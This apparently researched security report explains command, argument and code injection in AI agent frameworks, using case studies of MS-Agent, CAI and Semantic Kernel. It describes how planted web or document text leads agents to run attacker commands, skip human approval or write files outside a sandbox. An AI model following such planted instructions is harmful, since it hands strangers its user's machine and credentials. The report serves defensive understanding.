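# Command injection flaws in AI agent software, and why access to tools makes them more harmful

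## What command injection is and how an AI agent works

Command injection is a security flaw in which text that a program should treat as data changes the operating system command that the program runs. For example, a visitor types a file name or an email address into a form, the program inserts it into a command, and part of that text runs as an instruction. Programmers have known about the flaw for decades, and the usual fix takes a line or two of code, but it keeps appearing. Since 2025, researchers and suppliers have published a series of examples in AI agents, which are software in which a language model chooses actions and a surrounding program carries them out.

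Agents read web pages, emails and code written by strangers, so more outside text can end up in a command. They also tend to hold passwords, keys and permission to act for their users, so an injected command can do more damage. Security writers use "injection" for several faults in this software, and fixing one may not fix another.

### How a program hands work to a shell

Programs often get things done by starting other programs. A web application that has to show the contents of a folder need not contain its own code for listing files, because every Unix machine already has a small program, `ls`, that does the job. The quick way to start it is through the shell, the program that reads a line of text and runs it as operating system commands. The application joins some fixed text to the folder name that the user supplied and hands over the result. For a folder named `reports`, the line looks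 like this:

```
ls -l /home/reports
```

Shell lines have punctuation, though. A semicolon ends one command and begins another, and `date` is a program that prints today's date. If the user gives the folder name as `reports; date`, the application builds this:

```
ls -l /home/reports; date
```

The shell lists the folder and then prints the date, although the application's programmers never chose to run `date`. The shell received a single string that didn't mark which parts came from the programmer and which from a stranger, so it parsed the whole string as shell commands. Printing the date is harmless, but a stranger could run other commands the same way.

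*CWE-78*, the standard reference entry for this flaw, also uses a folder listing as an example. The entry is part of a catalogue of software flaw types from MITRE, an American non-profit organisation. An injected command runs with the privileges of the program that started it, whatever the visitor's own rights are. One of MITRE's examples is a web tool that starts database backups. The tool runs as a privileged user because ordinary users can't access the database, so any command a visitor injects has the same privileges. The activity may appear to come from the application or its owner.

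The standard repair leaves the shell out and passes the program and its arguments separately. In Python:

```
subprocess.run(["ls", "-l", "/home/" + folder])
```

Python now starts `ls` directly and gives it a list of arguments. If the user types `reports; date`, `ls` looks for a folder with that exact name, finds none and prints an error. The semicolon has no special meaning because no shell parses the line. Most languages offer both methods. In C, `system()` takes the whole command as one string, while `execve()` takes the arguments as a list. MITRE advises programmers to replace single-string functions with ones that take a list wherever they can, or to use a library function instead of an external program.

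A filter that strips out forbidden characters, such as semicolons, is likely to miss at least one, as MITRE warns. It also breaks legitimate input, such as an email subject line that contains a semicolon. A strict allowlist, which permits only the expected characters, works better for something like a user name but badly for free text. Separating the arguments stops a folder name from becoming a command, but the program must still check which folders the user may see.

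The catalogue entry also covers a simpler mistake, in which a program accepts an entire command from outside and passes it on to be run. In an ordinary web application, this happens because the programmer assumed no outsider could reach the input. Many AI agents are deliberately built this way, with a tool that runs whatever command line the model writes. Separating the arguments does not protect these agents, because the entire command is the input.

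### Command, argument and code injection

Command injection in the strict sense, CWE-78, means that outside text changes which operating system command a program runs. The folder example qualifies because `date` ran even though the programmer's line did not include it. MITRE's catalogue also has a broader class, CWE-77, titled "Command Injection", which also covers other command languages. An advisory that uses the phrase without a number may refer to either class.

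In argument injection (CWE-88), only the intended program runs, but outside text adds options that change its behaviour. MITRE's *CWE-88* gives the example of a script that lists files with `ls` and accepts only names made of letters, digits, underscores and hyphens. This check blocks semicolons and spaces, but it allows a name that begins with a hyphen, which `ls` treats as an option. In the example, `ls` then lists every subfolder, which the script was never meant to show. The script can prevent this by requiring names to start with a letter or digit, or by putting a bare double hyphen, which marks the end of the options, before the name.

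The fix for command injection does not fully prevent argument injection. Passing arguments as a list keeps one argument from being split into two, but the receiving program still treats an argument that starts with a hyphen as an option. MITRE cites a Python dependency manager that avoided command injection in its calls to Git, the version control program, but still let outsiders add options, which could allow code execution. Argument injection can therefore be as serious as command injection, depending on the program's options.

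In code injection (CWE-94), outside text runs as program code, such as Python, with no shell involved at the point of failure. MITRE's *CWE-94* gives a short script that asks for a list of numbers and adds them up. The script converts the typed text to numbers with `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code. Typing `3, 4` gives 7, but if someone types a Python expression that looks up the date, Python runs that too. The fix is to convert each item to a whole number and reject any that can't be converted.

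People most often confuse code injection with remote code execution. Remote code execution is a result, in which an outsider runs code of their choice on someone else's machine. Command injection can lead to it, and so can memory errors that involve no injection. MITRE complains that people frequently misuse CWE-94, its label for code injection, for any flaw with that result, and restricts the label to products that deliberately build code from their input. A useful way to classify a flaw is by the first interpreter that treated data as instructions. If that interpreter was a shell, the flaw is command injection, even when the injected command then starts Python.

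### The agent loop

Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026), in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, define an agent by what it can do: take in instructions and outside data, plan several steps, call tools and run code, and update its memory from the results. The language model at the centre only produces text. Everything that happens on a computer happens because an ordinary program acts on that text. Most agents use a cycle of reasoning, action and observation, which Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, lay out along these lines:

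1. The surrounding program puts together a text for the model. It contains the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), descriptions of the available tools, the user's request and the conversation so far.
2. The model works out a next step and emits a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. It might name a tool for listing folders and give `reports` as the argument.
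3. The surrounding program reads the tool call and executes it. This is where a file opens, an email goes out or a shell starts.
4. The program adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model, which either emits another tool call or writes its answer.

The cycle repeats until the model finishes the task or the program reaches a limit and stops.

Outside text can enter an agent at nearly every point. The user's request is outside text if the agent serves the public. Tool results are the largest source, since they include web pages, incoming emails, shared documents and files from other people's code repositories. Tool descriptions are also outside text when they come from someone else's server. This can happen with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tool servers. Memory can bring back text from an earlier session. A setting, a file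 name or a web request may also bypass the model and go straight to the surrounding program, which can mishandle it like any other software.

The model receives all its text as one sequence. Markers show where the system prompt ends and where a tool result begins, but as Hofer and colleagues point out, nothing in the model's architecture keeps the parts separate. The model processes an instruction inside an email the same way it processes an instruction from the user. Shell commands have the same problem when instructions and data share a single string, but a programmer can avoid it by passing `ls` its arguments as a list. Language models have no equivalent channel that accepts text and guarantees that the model will treat it only as data.

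### Misled models and mishandled text

Prompt injection is text that a model is given as material to work on but follows as an instruction. In the direct form, the attacker types it into the conversation. In the indirect form, the attacker places it in content that the agent fetches. Some models follow injected instructions far more often than others. Hofer and colleagues tested automated attacks on agents with simulated email, banking, travel and team chat accounts, and checked whether each agent had carried out the attacker's task. Their stronger method succeeded 45.2% of the time against Qwen3-4B, a small model with downloadable weights, and about 5% of the time against GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025.

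MITRE added prompt injection to its catalogue in November 2024 as *CWE-1427*, under the broad command injection class. This makes sense if one thinks of the prompt as a command to the model, but agents are easier to understand if the two are kept separate. Prompt injection is a failure in the model, while command injection is a failure in the program around it, and either part can fail while the other works correctly.

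In MITRE's own example of prompt injection, a chatbot explains the difference between two catalogue entries. A user adds a sentence to one of the entry numbers, and the chatbot ends its answer with a pirate verse about a parrot, without running any command. A flaw in GitLab, a platform for storing and managing code, could have worse effects, and its published description doesn't mention a shell either. *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting in GitLab* (2025), a copy of the public record kept by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, describes how an attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue, an entry in a project's task tracker.

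Command injection can also happen when nobody has misled the model. For example, a user asks an agent to list a folder named `reports; date`. The model correctly copies the name into a tool call, but the surrounding program joins it to a shell line, and the shell runs `date` as a separate command. A more careful model would have made the same call, so only the programmer can fix this flaw.

Command injection happens in an agent when a stranger's text misleads the model into making a tool call with an argument the stranger chose, and the surrounding program pastes that argument into a command. Programmers who would never trust input from a web form sometimes trust the model's output, perhaps because it comes from inside their own system. MITRE's catalogue also has a type for this weakness, CWE-1426, which covers products that fail to properly check what a generative model returns.

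On November 25, 2026, Amazon disclosed a flaw of this kind in Kiro Web, its hosted coding agent. The record, which CIRCL's *CWE-1427* reproduces, lists the flaw under both OS command injection and prompt injection. Kiro Web mishandled content that mixed data with markup. If the agent repeated crafted content back to the user, an outsider with no account could run commands in the subscriber's hosted development environment. The flaw depended on the model, and Amazon named DeepSeek v3.2, GLM-5, Qwen3-coder-next and two MiniMax models as examples. Amazon did not explain why, but the most likely reason is that these models repeated the content in a form that others did not. Amazon has fixed the service, and customers don't need to do anything.

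Attacks are harder to classify when an agent has a general shell tool. If a web page misleads the model into writing a command, and the tool runs it as designed, a stranger has chosen the command even though the program joined its strings correctly. Some would call that prompt injection alone. Others would count it as command injection, because the catalogue's definition includes programs that pass on a whole command from outside. MITRE lists a framework whose maths component turned users' questions into Python and ran it. It files the case under code injection and, in the same line, calls it a variant of prompt injection. The label matters less than who has to change what, because better string handling would not protect an agent that runs any command it gets, and a model that is harder to mislead would not fix the folder tool.

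Academic research has focused mostly on attacks against the model. Hossain and colleagues reviewed 85 papers on agent security from 2023 to 2025. About 66% dealt mainly with what they call the perception layer, which includes prompt injection and jailbreaking (getting a model to produce content its makers prohibit). Only 4.7% dealt with the action layer, which covers tool misuse, code injection and escapes from sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to separate running code from the rest of a machine.

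### The confused deputy

In both kinds of flaw, a program ends up using its own authority for somebody who lacks it. Such a program is called a confused deputy, a name that comes from an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Norm Hardy recounts the incident in *The Confused Deputy* (1988) and calls his story "nearly true" because he changed some inessential details.

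Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. The compiler kept statistics on its own use in a system directory, so the company gave it permission to write files there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the operating system checked the compiler's permission and allowed the write. The debugging output replaced the billing information.

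Most of the paper is about why the obvious fixes fail. The compiler could refuse to write output to other directories, but people had good reasons to send it there. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one was added. Hardy insists that the code for writing the output was correct when it was written and became wrong when the company gave the compiler the extra permission. Connecting a new account to an existing agent creates the same problem, since a tool that was harmless before may not be harmless once it can use that account.

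Hardy wrote that the compiler "serves two masters", because it had authority from both the user who ran it and the company. It had no way to state which authority it was using for a given file. Tymshare first added a way to switch between the two, but soon found that some applications needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant the right to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would write only to that file. A file name alone would not give it access.

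An agent that acts on a stranger's email is a confused deputy, but it faces a problem the compiler did not. The compiler got its file name from a user who was entitled to supply one, while the agent also reads text from people who have no right to instruct it, and it cannot reliably tell their text from its user's.

### CVE, CWE and CVSS

Public reports of software flaws use three systems with similar abbreviations. A CVE number identifies one flaw in a particular product or in code that several products share. A CWE number, such as CWE-78, identifies a type of flaw. A CVSS score rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10.

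Organisations authorised by the CVE Program assign CVE numbers. The organisation is often the supplier of the faulty product, as Amazon was for Kiro Web. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since August 25, the body closest to the product gets the first chance to assign a number. If the flaw is already public and that body declines or doesn't respond within 72 hours, a higher body in the program decides whether there is a flaw and has someone else assign the number. A record must name an affected product, describe the flaw and link to at least one other public source, and anyone can dispute it.

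Some CVE rules matter particularly for agents. Insecure default settings should normally count as flaws. An incomplete fix may get a new CVE number, so two CVEs for one product can reflect two attempts to repair the same flaw. But bypassing an "inherently imperfect" defence should not count by itself, and a filter that estimates whether a prompt is malicious seems to be one. Many successful prompt injections may therefore never get a CVE number.

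The CVE Program requires each record to include a type or cause and recommends using CWE for this. The label's accuracy depends on the person who fills in the record. On December 3, 2026, IBM published a record for its IBM i operating system under the CWE number for prompt injection. The record, which is also in CIRCL's list, seems to be mislabeled, because it describes a library call that could let a user's code run with administrator privileges and doesn't mention a language model.

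The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) rates CVSS scores in current versions as medium from 4.0 to 6.9, high from 7.0 to 8.9 and critical from 9.0. The *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document*, from FIRST, the international association of security response teams behind CVSS, explains that the base score assumes the "reasonable worst case" across the places where people use the software and does not measure the danger to any one user. Scores can also differ between versions. Kiro Web's flaw scores 8.8 under version 3.1 and 7.5 under version 4.0.

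Until recently, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the database, scored the severity of every flaw itself, even if the submitter had already done so. CVE submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in April NIST stopped trying to keep up. It now adds details only to the records it considers most important, and no longer routinely scores a flaw that was submitted with a score (NIST, 2026). For many of the newer flaws in agent software, the only official score comes from whoever filed the record, which is often the company that made the product.

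## MS-Agent and CAI: text the agent reads becomes a command

MS-Agent is a code library for building agents, from ModelScope, Alibaba's platform for sharing AI models. One of its tools takes shell commands written by the model and runs them on the machine that hosts the agent, so anyone who can influence what the model writes may also influence what the machine runs.

The public account of this flaw, CVE-2026-2256, is *MS-Agent does not properly sanitize commands sent to its shell tool* (2026), from the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which helps researchers and suppliers disclose software flaws. An attacker could type the harmful text into a chat or leave it in material that the agent would later read. For example, a user makes an ordinary request for the agent to summarise a document or analyse some code, the model follows text hidden in it, and the resulting command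 goes to the shell tool.

### Why MS-Agent's filter failed

Before running a command, MS-Agent used a function called `check_safe()` to compare it with a denylist of regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text, and rejected it if any pattern matched. An attacker could still write a harmful command that matched none of the patterns.

More patterns would not have solved this, because the filter checks the text of a command, and commands with the same effect can be written in a great many ways. Like the character filters that MITRE warns about, the list is likely to miss some. The CERT Coordination Center calls this kind of filtering "inherently fragile" and recommends a strict allowlist instead. Deciding what to forbid is also a problem, because the user may want to delete a folder or upload a file, and the text of the command doesn't show who wanted it.

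Injected commands ran with the privileges of the MS-Agent process. Depending on those privileges, an attacker could change system files, copy data the agent could read, install something that survives a restart, or move on to other machines on the network. The center advises users to run such agents in a sandbox or with as few privileges as possible, and to give MS-Agent only content they trust or have checked. The last recommendation is hard to follow because people often use agents to read things they haven't checked.

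The severity score seems too low for these consequences. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2668* (2026), an entry in Google's database of flaws in open-source packages, lists a score of 6.5, or medium. That score is based on low effects on confidentiality and integrity (whether an attacker can alter data) and no effect on availability. But someone who can run any operating system command can usually delete files or stop programs. Changing only these three effects to high raises the CVSS score to 9.8, or to 8.8 if the attack also needs a user to point the agent at the harmful content. A well-isolated agent would limit the damage, but the score is supposed to describe a reasonable worst case.

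### Whether MS-Agent has a fix

The center notified ModelScope on January 15, 2026. By March 2, when it published, it had received neither a statement nor a patch.

Snyk, a company that sells tools for finding software flaws, now tells users to upgrade to version 1.6.0 in *Arbitrary Command Injection Affecting ms-agent package, versions [0,1.6.0)* (2026). That version came out on March 23, according to *ms-agent*, the project's page on PyPI, the index from which most people install Python packages. This looks like a fix, but Snyk doesn't explain what changed in the filter, and OSV named no fixed version in July. OSV lists 1.6.0rc1, a test release of 1.6.0, as the last affected version, while Snyk lists every version before 1.6.0 as affected. OSV may have listed 1.6.0rc1 only because it was the newest version when the researcher, Itamar Yochpaz, reported the flaw. Relying on the filter in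 1.6.0 would be unwise without confirmation from ModelScope.

### CAI's remote-login tool

CAI (Cybersecurity AI) is an agent framework for security testing made by the Spanish company Alias Robotics. A tester names a target, such as a client's website, and the agent looks for weaknesses in it. Security-testing agents take in untrusted input from their targets by design, as the abstract for *Counteroffensive AI*, a 2026 talk at the TROOPERS security conference, points out, so they can't follow advice to read only trusted content. The owner of a hostile target can plant text in it for the agent to read.

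One of CAI's tools logs in to another computer over SSH, the standard protocol for remote login, and runs a command there. The tool joins the other computer's address, a port number, a user name, a password and the command into a single line, which a shell on the tester's own machine parses before the login program starts. Any shell punctuation in these inputs can therefore take effect on the tester's machine.

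The programmers knew about this danger and escaped the password and the command, marking special characters so that the shell would treat them as plain text. They did not escape the other three inputs. Perhaps they expected odd characters in passwords but not in user names, which is reasonable for honest users but not for a hostile target. The resulting flaw, CVE-2025-67511, was published in December 2025 with a severity score of 9.6.

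The maintainers' advisory, which OSV's *PYSEC-2026-302* (2026) reproduces, includes a small experiment by Edoardo Ottavianelli, who found the flaw. He set up a web page with fake login details and put a harmless command in both the user name and the password, each of which would create a file if it ran. He then asked CAI to assess the site. The agent found the details and tried to log in with them. The command in the user name ran on the machine hosting CAI, but the one in the password did not, because the programmers had escaped only the password.

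### A search tool that needed no approval

The second CAI flaw, CVE-2026-25130, is in a tool for finding files. The model supplies a folder and other arguments, and the tool adds them to a command that runs `find`, the standard Unix file-search program. CAI normally requires a person to approve risky commands, but it classified `find` as safe and ran it without approval.

Searching for files is usually harmless, but the search program has options that make it start other programs. CAI's approval rule went by the program's name and ignored its arguments. A web page could mislead the model into adding such an option, and the tool would then run the attacker's command without requesting approval. The maintainers' advisory, copied in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-303* (2026), describes this as completely bypassing the human check and carries a score of 9.6.

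This is argument injection. NVD's *CVE-2026-25130 Detail* lists it under CWE-78, command injection, which also fits because the tool passes unchecked text to a shell. But if only the shell were removed, the search program would still act on the dangerous option. CAI also needed to restrict the options or ask for approval whenever the arguments could start another program.

An allowlist can therefore also fail if it permits more than its author realised. CAI's list included a program for one of its functions, but this also allowed everything else the program can do.

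### Which CAI versions are safe

Security databases differ on both flaws. For the remote-login flaw, Snyk's *Arbitrary Command Injection Affecting cai-framework package, versions [0,]* (2025) lists every version as affected and mentions a fix the developers had written but not released. GitLab's *CVE-2025-67511* (2025) and the maintainers' advisory both give 0.5.9 as the last affected version, though GitLab's entry lists no solution.

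The dates explain most of the disagreement. Snyk published its entry on December 10, 2025, and pepy.tech's download statistics page, *cai-framework*, dates version 0.5.10 to December 19. The unreleased fix most likely went into 0.5.10, so Snyk's entry is probably out of date.

Version 0.5.10 still has the file-search flaw. When the maintainers disclosed it on January 30, 2026, they had put a fix in the public code repository but not in a package on PyPI. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25130* (2026) lists no solution for this flaw either, and here it seems to be right about the package, because pepy.tech still shows 0.5.10 as the newest release. The package was downloaded about 2,500 times in a month, and every one of those copies has the flaw.

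Alias Robotics has released newer versions of CAI elsewhere. In its April 2026 announcement of *CAI v1.0.4*, the company promises stronger prompt security and a clearer display when the agent is about to run a sensitive command. A version built from the repository after the January fix should be safe from the file-search flaw, but users who install CAI from PyPI in the usual way don't get that version.

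### Whether the model stops such text

In all these cases, the harmful text has to go through the model, which could in principle refuse to pass it on. The two CAI advisories show that a model sometimes doesn't refuse, but neither names the model or gives a success rate, so we can't tell from them how often this happens.

The search-tool attack also requires much more persuasion than the remote-login attack. The attacker's page has to tell the agent which tool to use and how, and a model that has learned to ignore instructions in web pages might well ignore that one. In the remote-login attack, the page offers what look like login details, and security testers routinely try login details they find on a target. A model could therefore follow its user's wishes and still pass the text to the tool. To prevent this, it would have to notice that the user name looked wrong and know that the tool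 would mishandle it.

Better models resist planted instructions more often, as GPT-5 did in the tests by Hofer and colleagues. Those tests used simulated accounts, so the rates may not carry over to shell commands. GPT-5 still failed about one time in twenty, which is a lot when a stranger can easily put the same text on many pages. Escaping the user name would have stopped Ottavianelli's command regardless of what the model did.

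### Flaw or feature

A shell tool is meant to run the commands the model writes, so if a web page misleads the model and the tool runs a harmful command, it isn't obvious that the tool has a vulnerability.

The case for calling it a feature is fairly good. The tool did what its documentation promised, and the mistake happened in the model. No change to the tool could remove the danger while leaving it able to run arbitrary commands. Whoever connects an agent to a shell also decides what it reads and which privileges it has, so perhaps that person should provide the sandbox. For MS-Agent, the CVE Program's rules support this view, because under them bypassing an "inherently imperfect" defence should not count as a vulnerability by itself. MS-Agent's denylist, which the CERT Coordination Center considers inherently fragile, sounds like such a defence.

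On the other side, MS-Agent came with a function called `check_safe()`, and a developer could reasonably assume that it did what its name suggests. If the filter was never meant to keep attackers out, then the framework gave the model an unprotected shell by default, and the same CVE rules normally count insecure defaults as flaws. Suppliers also know that agents read text from strangers and that models sometimes obey it. A design that is safe only if this never happens is a poor one, and the supplier is in a better position to change it than each user separately.

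The argument is easier to settle when a project has said what its controls are for. Network-AI, a program that coordinates several agents, limits their shell commands with an allowlist. This list is the main control against a compromised agent, according to the project's threat model, which sets out the attacks the software should withstand. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-54051*, versions before 5.9.1 compared the whole command line with patterns that permitted, for example, any command starting with `git`. They then passed the line to a shell, which could run a second command contained in it. The developers treated this as a flaw, even though an attacker would first need control of an agent. Version 5.9.1 separates the program from its arguments and starts it without a shell.

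By that standard, both CAI cases are flaws. The remote-login tool was supposed to run commands on another computer, but it ran them on the tester's. The search tool skipped an approval step that users had reason to rely on. MS-Agent is less clear because ModelScope has not explained what it meant the filter to do, but the name and the default setting suggest a flaw. The classification also affects developers, because tools that scan a project's dependencies for known flaws use records like these. A developer who uses MS-Agent can therefore get a warning about CVE-2026-2256, which would not be possible if everyone had agreed that the shell tool was working as designed and no record had been created.

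## Semantic Kernel: injection through a search filter and a file-transfer function

MS-Agent and CAI ran injected commands through tools meant for starting programs, but an agent without such a tool can also be unsafe, as two flaws in Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's open-source framework for building agents, show. One let a stranger run commands through an agent that could only search for hotels. The other let a stranger move a file out of a sandbox and onto the machine that hosted the agent. Microsoft's researchers found both flaws and described them in detail on May 7, 2026, about three months after the first public advisory.

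A framework like Semantic Kernel contains the code that turns a model's tool call into a function call. Developers use it to avoid writing that code for every agent, but each agent they build with it inherits any mistakes in the code. More than 27,000 people have starred Semantic Kernel on GitHub.

### How a hotel search ran code

To demonstrate the first flaw, CVE-2026-26030, the researchers built a small hotel finder. It kept its hotel records in the computer's memory and had a search tool that took a city name. When a user writes "Find hotels in Paris", the model outputs a call to the search tool with `Paris` as the city. The framework discards the hotels in other cities, then ranks the rest by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text.

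The flaw was in the step that discards hotels. To make the filter, the framework wrote a line of Python around the city name:

```
lambda x: x.city == 'Paris'
```

`lambda` creates an unnamed function, which here takes a hotel record, `x`, and checks whether its city is Paris. The line was still text, so the framework passed it to `eval`, which runs text as code, and used the resulting function to filter the records.

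The model supplied the city name, and the framework put it between the quotation marks without checking or escaping it. Even an honest user's search for the Italian city L'Aquila would fail, because Python would read the apostrophe as the closing quotation mark and the rest of the line would not be valid code. An attacker could choose a value that kept the line valid, and the framework would run the attacker's code. In the demonstration, a single prompt made the hotel finder open the Windows calculator on its host machine.

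The hotel finder's developer had not given the model a way to run commands, but the framework ran code on every search. Someone who only wanted a hotel search had little reason to suspect this.

MITRE's public record, *Microsoft Semantic Kernel InMemoryVectorStore filter functionality vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026), lists the flaw as code injection (CWE-94). That seems right, because Python was the first interpreter to execute the city name as code, even if the injected Python then started a shell command. Microsoft's entry (2026) instead uses CWE-749, the label for software that exposes a dangerous function.

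### Which agents were exposed

The flaw affected versions of the Semantic Kernel Python package before 1.39.4. To exploit it, an attacker had to be able to influence the agent's input through prompt injection, for example by typing into a public chat window or planting text in something the agent would read. The agent also had to use Semantic Kernel's search plugin with the in-memory vector store in its default configuration. A vector store is a database that finds records by similarity of meaning.

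The second condition probably meant that many agents in serious use weren't vulnerable, since an in-memory store mostly suits prototypes and small collections. In the advisory reproduced in GitLab's *CVE-2026-26030* (2026), the maintainers advise anyone who can't upgrade to avoid using the store in production. Vulnerable prototypes can still be a risk, because developers often run them on the same machines where they keep their passwords and keys.

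The CVE record gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10. Wiz's *CVE-2026-26030*, an entry in a security company's database, gives 9.9, the score the CVSS formula produces from the CVE record's settings. Neither score reflects how many agents use the in-memory store.

Wiz dates the fixed version to February 10, nine days before the advisory, so the fix was public before most users had a reason to install it. On February 20, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) noted in the record that it knew of no exploitation.

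That was only a day after the advisory. Upgrading doesn't show whether someone used the flaw earlier, so Microsoft advises users to examine the whole period when they ran a vulnerable version. They should look for programs that the agent's process had no reason to start, unusual outgoing connections, and changes that would let an intruder return. If they find any, they should treat the machine as compromised and replace every password and key the agent could reach.

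### Why the denylist failed

Semantic Kernel's developers had foreseen that a filter might contain harmful code. Before running one, the framework parsed it into a syntax tree, a structure that shows which parts of the code are names, comparisons or function calls. It rejected any filter that was not a single `lambda` expression or that contained a name from a list of dangerous ones. It ran the remaining filters without Python's usual built-in functions.

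This was more careful than MS-Agent's filter, which compared the text of a command with patterns. The researchers still got past it because the list lacked some of the names it needed, the `lambda` rule restricted the outer form of the code but not its contents, and removing the built-in functions left other ways to do the same things.

Python code is especially hard to restrict with a denylist because a running program can inspect its own objects and follow the links between them. Code can therefore reach a forbidden function by many routes, some of which don't use the function's usual name. A denylist has to block all of these routes, including any that a newly installed library adds, because an attacker needs only one.

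### The fix in version 1.39.4

The repaired version mostly specifies what a filter may contain. It has four checks:

- The framework accepts only certain kinds of code in the syntax tree, such as comparisons, true-or-false logic, arithmetic and fixed values.
- If a filter calls a function, that function must be on a separate allowlist.
- A denylist blocks the attributes that lead from an ordinary object into Python's internals.
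- The only name that may stand alone is the filter's own parameter, `x` in the hotel example, so the filter can't refer to anything else in the program.

Three of these are allowlists, and the remaining one is a denylist that serves as an extra barrier. Strict limits remove little useful function here because a filter's task is narrow. A hotel search needs to compare a city with a name, not open files or start programs.

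A simpler repair for the hotel search would keep the city out of the code altogether:

```
lambda x: x.city == city
```

Here the variable `city` holds whatever the model supplied. Python compares its contents with the record and never parses them as code, so any text works, including L'Aquila. Giving `ls` its arguments in a list follows the same idea. The four checks that Microsoft describes instead limit what the text can do once Python parses it. A framework that also accepts whole filters written as text would still need such checks, but they are a roundabout solution for a single value.

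### A download function that the model could call

In the second flaw, CVE-2026-25592, the framework gave the model access to a function that only developers should have been able to call. The function saved files to whatever path the model specified. This is not command injection, because no shell or other interpreter treated data as instructions.

The mistake was in the package for .NET, Microsoft's platform for applications written in languages such as C#. Semantic Kernel has a plugin that lets an agent run Python code in a sandbox in Microsoft's cloud. The sandbox has its own file system, so code inside it can't access files on the host, the machine where the agent itself runs. To move files between the two, the plugin has upload and download functions, which both run on the host.

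Developers using the .NET package label a function to give the model access to it as a tool. The download function had this label by accident, so the model received a description of the function and its arguments, including the location on the host where the function would save the file. The function did not check that location.

This bypassed the sandbox. Code inside it still couldn't reach the host's disk, but the download function could, because it ran on the host with the agent's privileges. An attacker who misled the model could make it save a harmful file anywhere the agent could write. Operating systems automatically run programs from certain folders, so writing a file to one of them can lead to remote code execution.

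The upload function in both the .NET and Python packages accepted any location on the host, so an attacker could use it to copy private files, such as login keys, into the sandbox.

The download function was reasonably safe while only the developer's own code called it, but became dangerous when the label also let the model call it. Hardy's compiler at Tymshare became unsafe in much the same way, when the company gave it an extra permission.

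MITRE's *Semantic Kernel has an Arbitrary File Write via AI Agent Function Calling* (2026) lists the flaw as path traversal (CWE-22), in which external text directs a program to a file outside its intended folder. This category covers the missing check on the file's location but not the accidental exposure of the download function. CWE-749, which Microsoft applied to the search filter, arguably fits the download function better.

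### The fix in version 1.71.0

Version 1.71.0 of the .NET package removes the label, which hides the download function from the model so that the model can't call it. Microsoft considers this enough to stop the attack. The developers also added a check for applications that call the function from their own code. The check converts the location into a full path, resolving any shortcuts that might lead elsewhere, then compares the result with a list of permitted folders.

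Uploads are now off by default. According to Miggo, a security company, a developer has to turn on a setting called `EnableDangerousFileUploads` and list the permitted folders. With that name, developers are unlikely to enable the setting without noticing the risk. For users who couldn't upgrade, the advisory suggested a filter that inspects each call to either function and accepts only listed locations.

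The CVE record initially gave the wrong version, 1.70.0, as the fix. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-25592* (2026) preserves that text, dated February 6. The maintainers had changed the version to 1.71.0 by February 18. Microsoft counts every version before 1.71.0 as vulnerable, so anyone who upgraded to 1.70.0 needs to upgrade again.

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-531* (2026) also lists the flaw under the Python package, probably because of the upload function, but Microsoft's instructions for checking exposure mention only .NET, so Python users have less guidance. As of February 9, CISA knew of no exploitation of this flaw either.

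### Earlier studies of frameworks and agents

Academic researchers had already found many flaws like the one in the search filter. In *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) examined 11 frameworks, including the widely used LangChain and LlamaIndex but not Semantic Kernel. In the version presented at a conference in October 2024, they reported 20 flaws. Developers confirmed 17 of these, and 13 received CVE numbers. Nineteen could lead to remote code execution (RCE), and the other let an attacker read and write files. The usual cause was that the framework asked a model to write code and then ran it without adequate checks.

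The researchers also tested 51 applications that seemed likely to have such flaws, and attacked 17 of them successfully. That proportion somewhat understates the danger, because 13 of the others didn't work properly and 10 couldn't run code at all, which leaves 17 successes among 28 applications. But because all 51 already looked exposed, the result is weak evidence about AI applications in general. Only two of the 51 were clearly protected by a safeguard around running code, which was to run it in the user's browser instead of on the server.

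Two of the findings foreshadowed the later flaws in Semantic Kernel. PandasAI, a library for asking questions about tables of data, restricted which words and functions the model's Python could use, and the researchers got around the restrictions. Auto-GPT was the only framework of the 11 in which they found no flaw, because it ran code in separate containers, a form of sandbox. Other researchers had earlier escaped from that sandbox by overwriting its configuration file. By 2024, there was published evidence that restricting Python code is difficult and that careless file access can defeat a sandbox.

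In *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied finished agents instead of frameworks. They chose 20 popular open-source agents that people could use over the web and found 34 previously unknown flaws in 14 of them, including code injection, command injection and injection into database queries. They confirmed on their own servers that all 34 were exploitable, and 23 had received CVE numbers by publication. The two studies used different methods and mostly different software, so the higher count doesn't mean agents had become less secure.

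AutoGPT appears in both studies, with three flaws in this one. Liu, Zhang and colleagues point out that some developers isolate the tool meant to run code but leave dangerous function calls elsewhere, such as in the part that interprets the model's replies. Semantic Kernel fits this description because its code-running plugin had a cloud sandbox, while its search filter ran Python on the host.

Researchers have since found more flaws. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* (2026) reports 36 flaws in 16 of 20 agents, though these let an attacker exhaust an agent's resources, not run commands. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Microsoft warns AI agents are being 'AutoJack'-ed by browsing untrusted websites* that Microsoft has also described flaws in AutoGen Studio, another of its agent tools.

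### Whether the model is at fault

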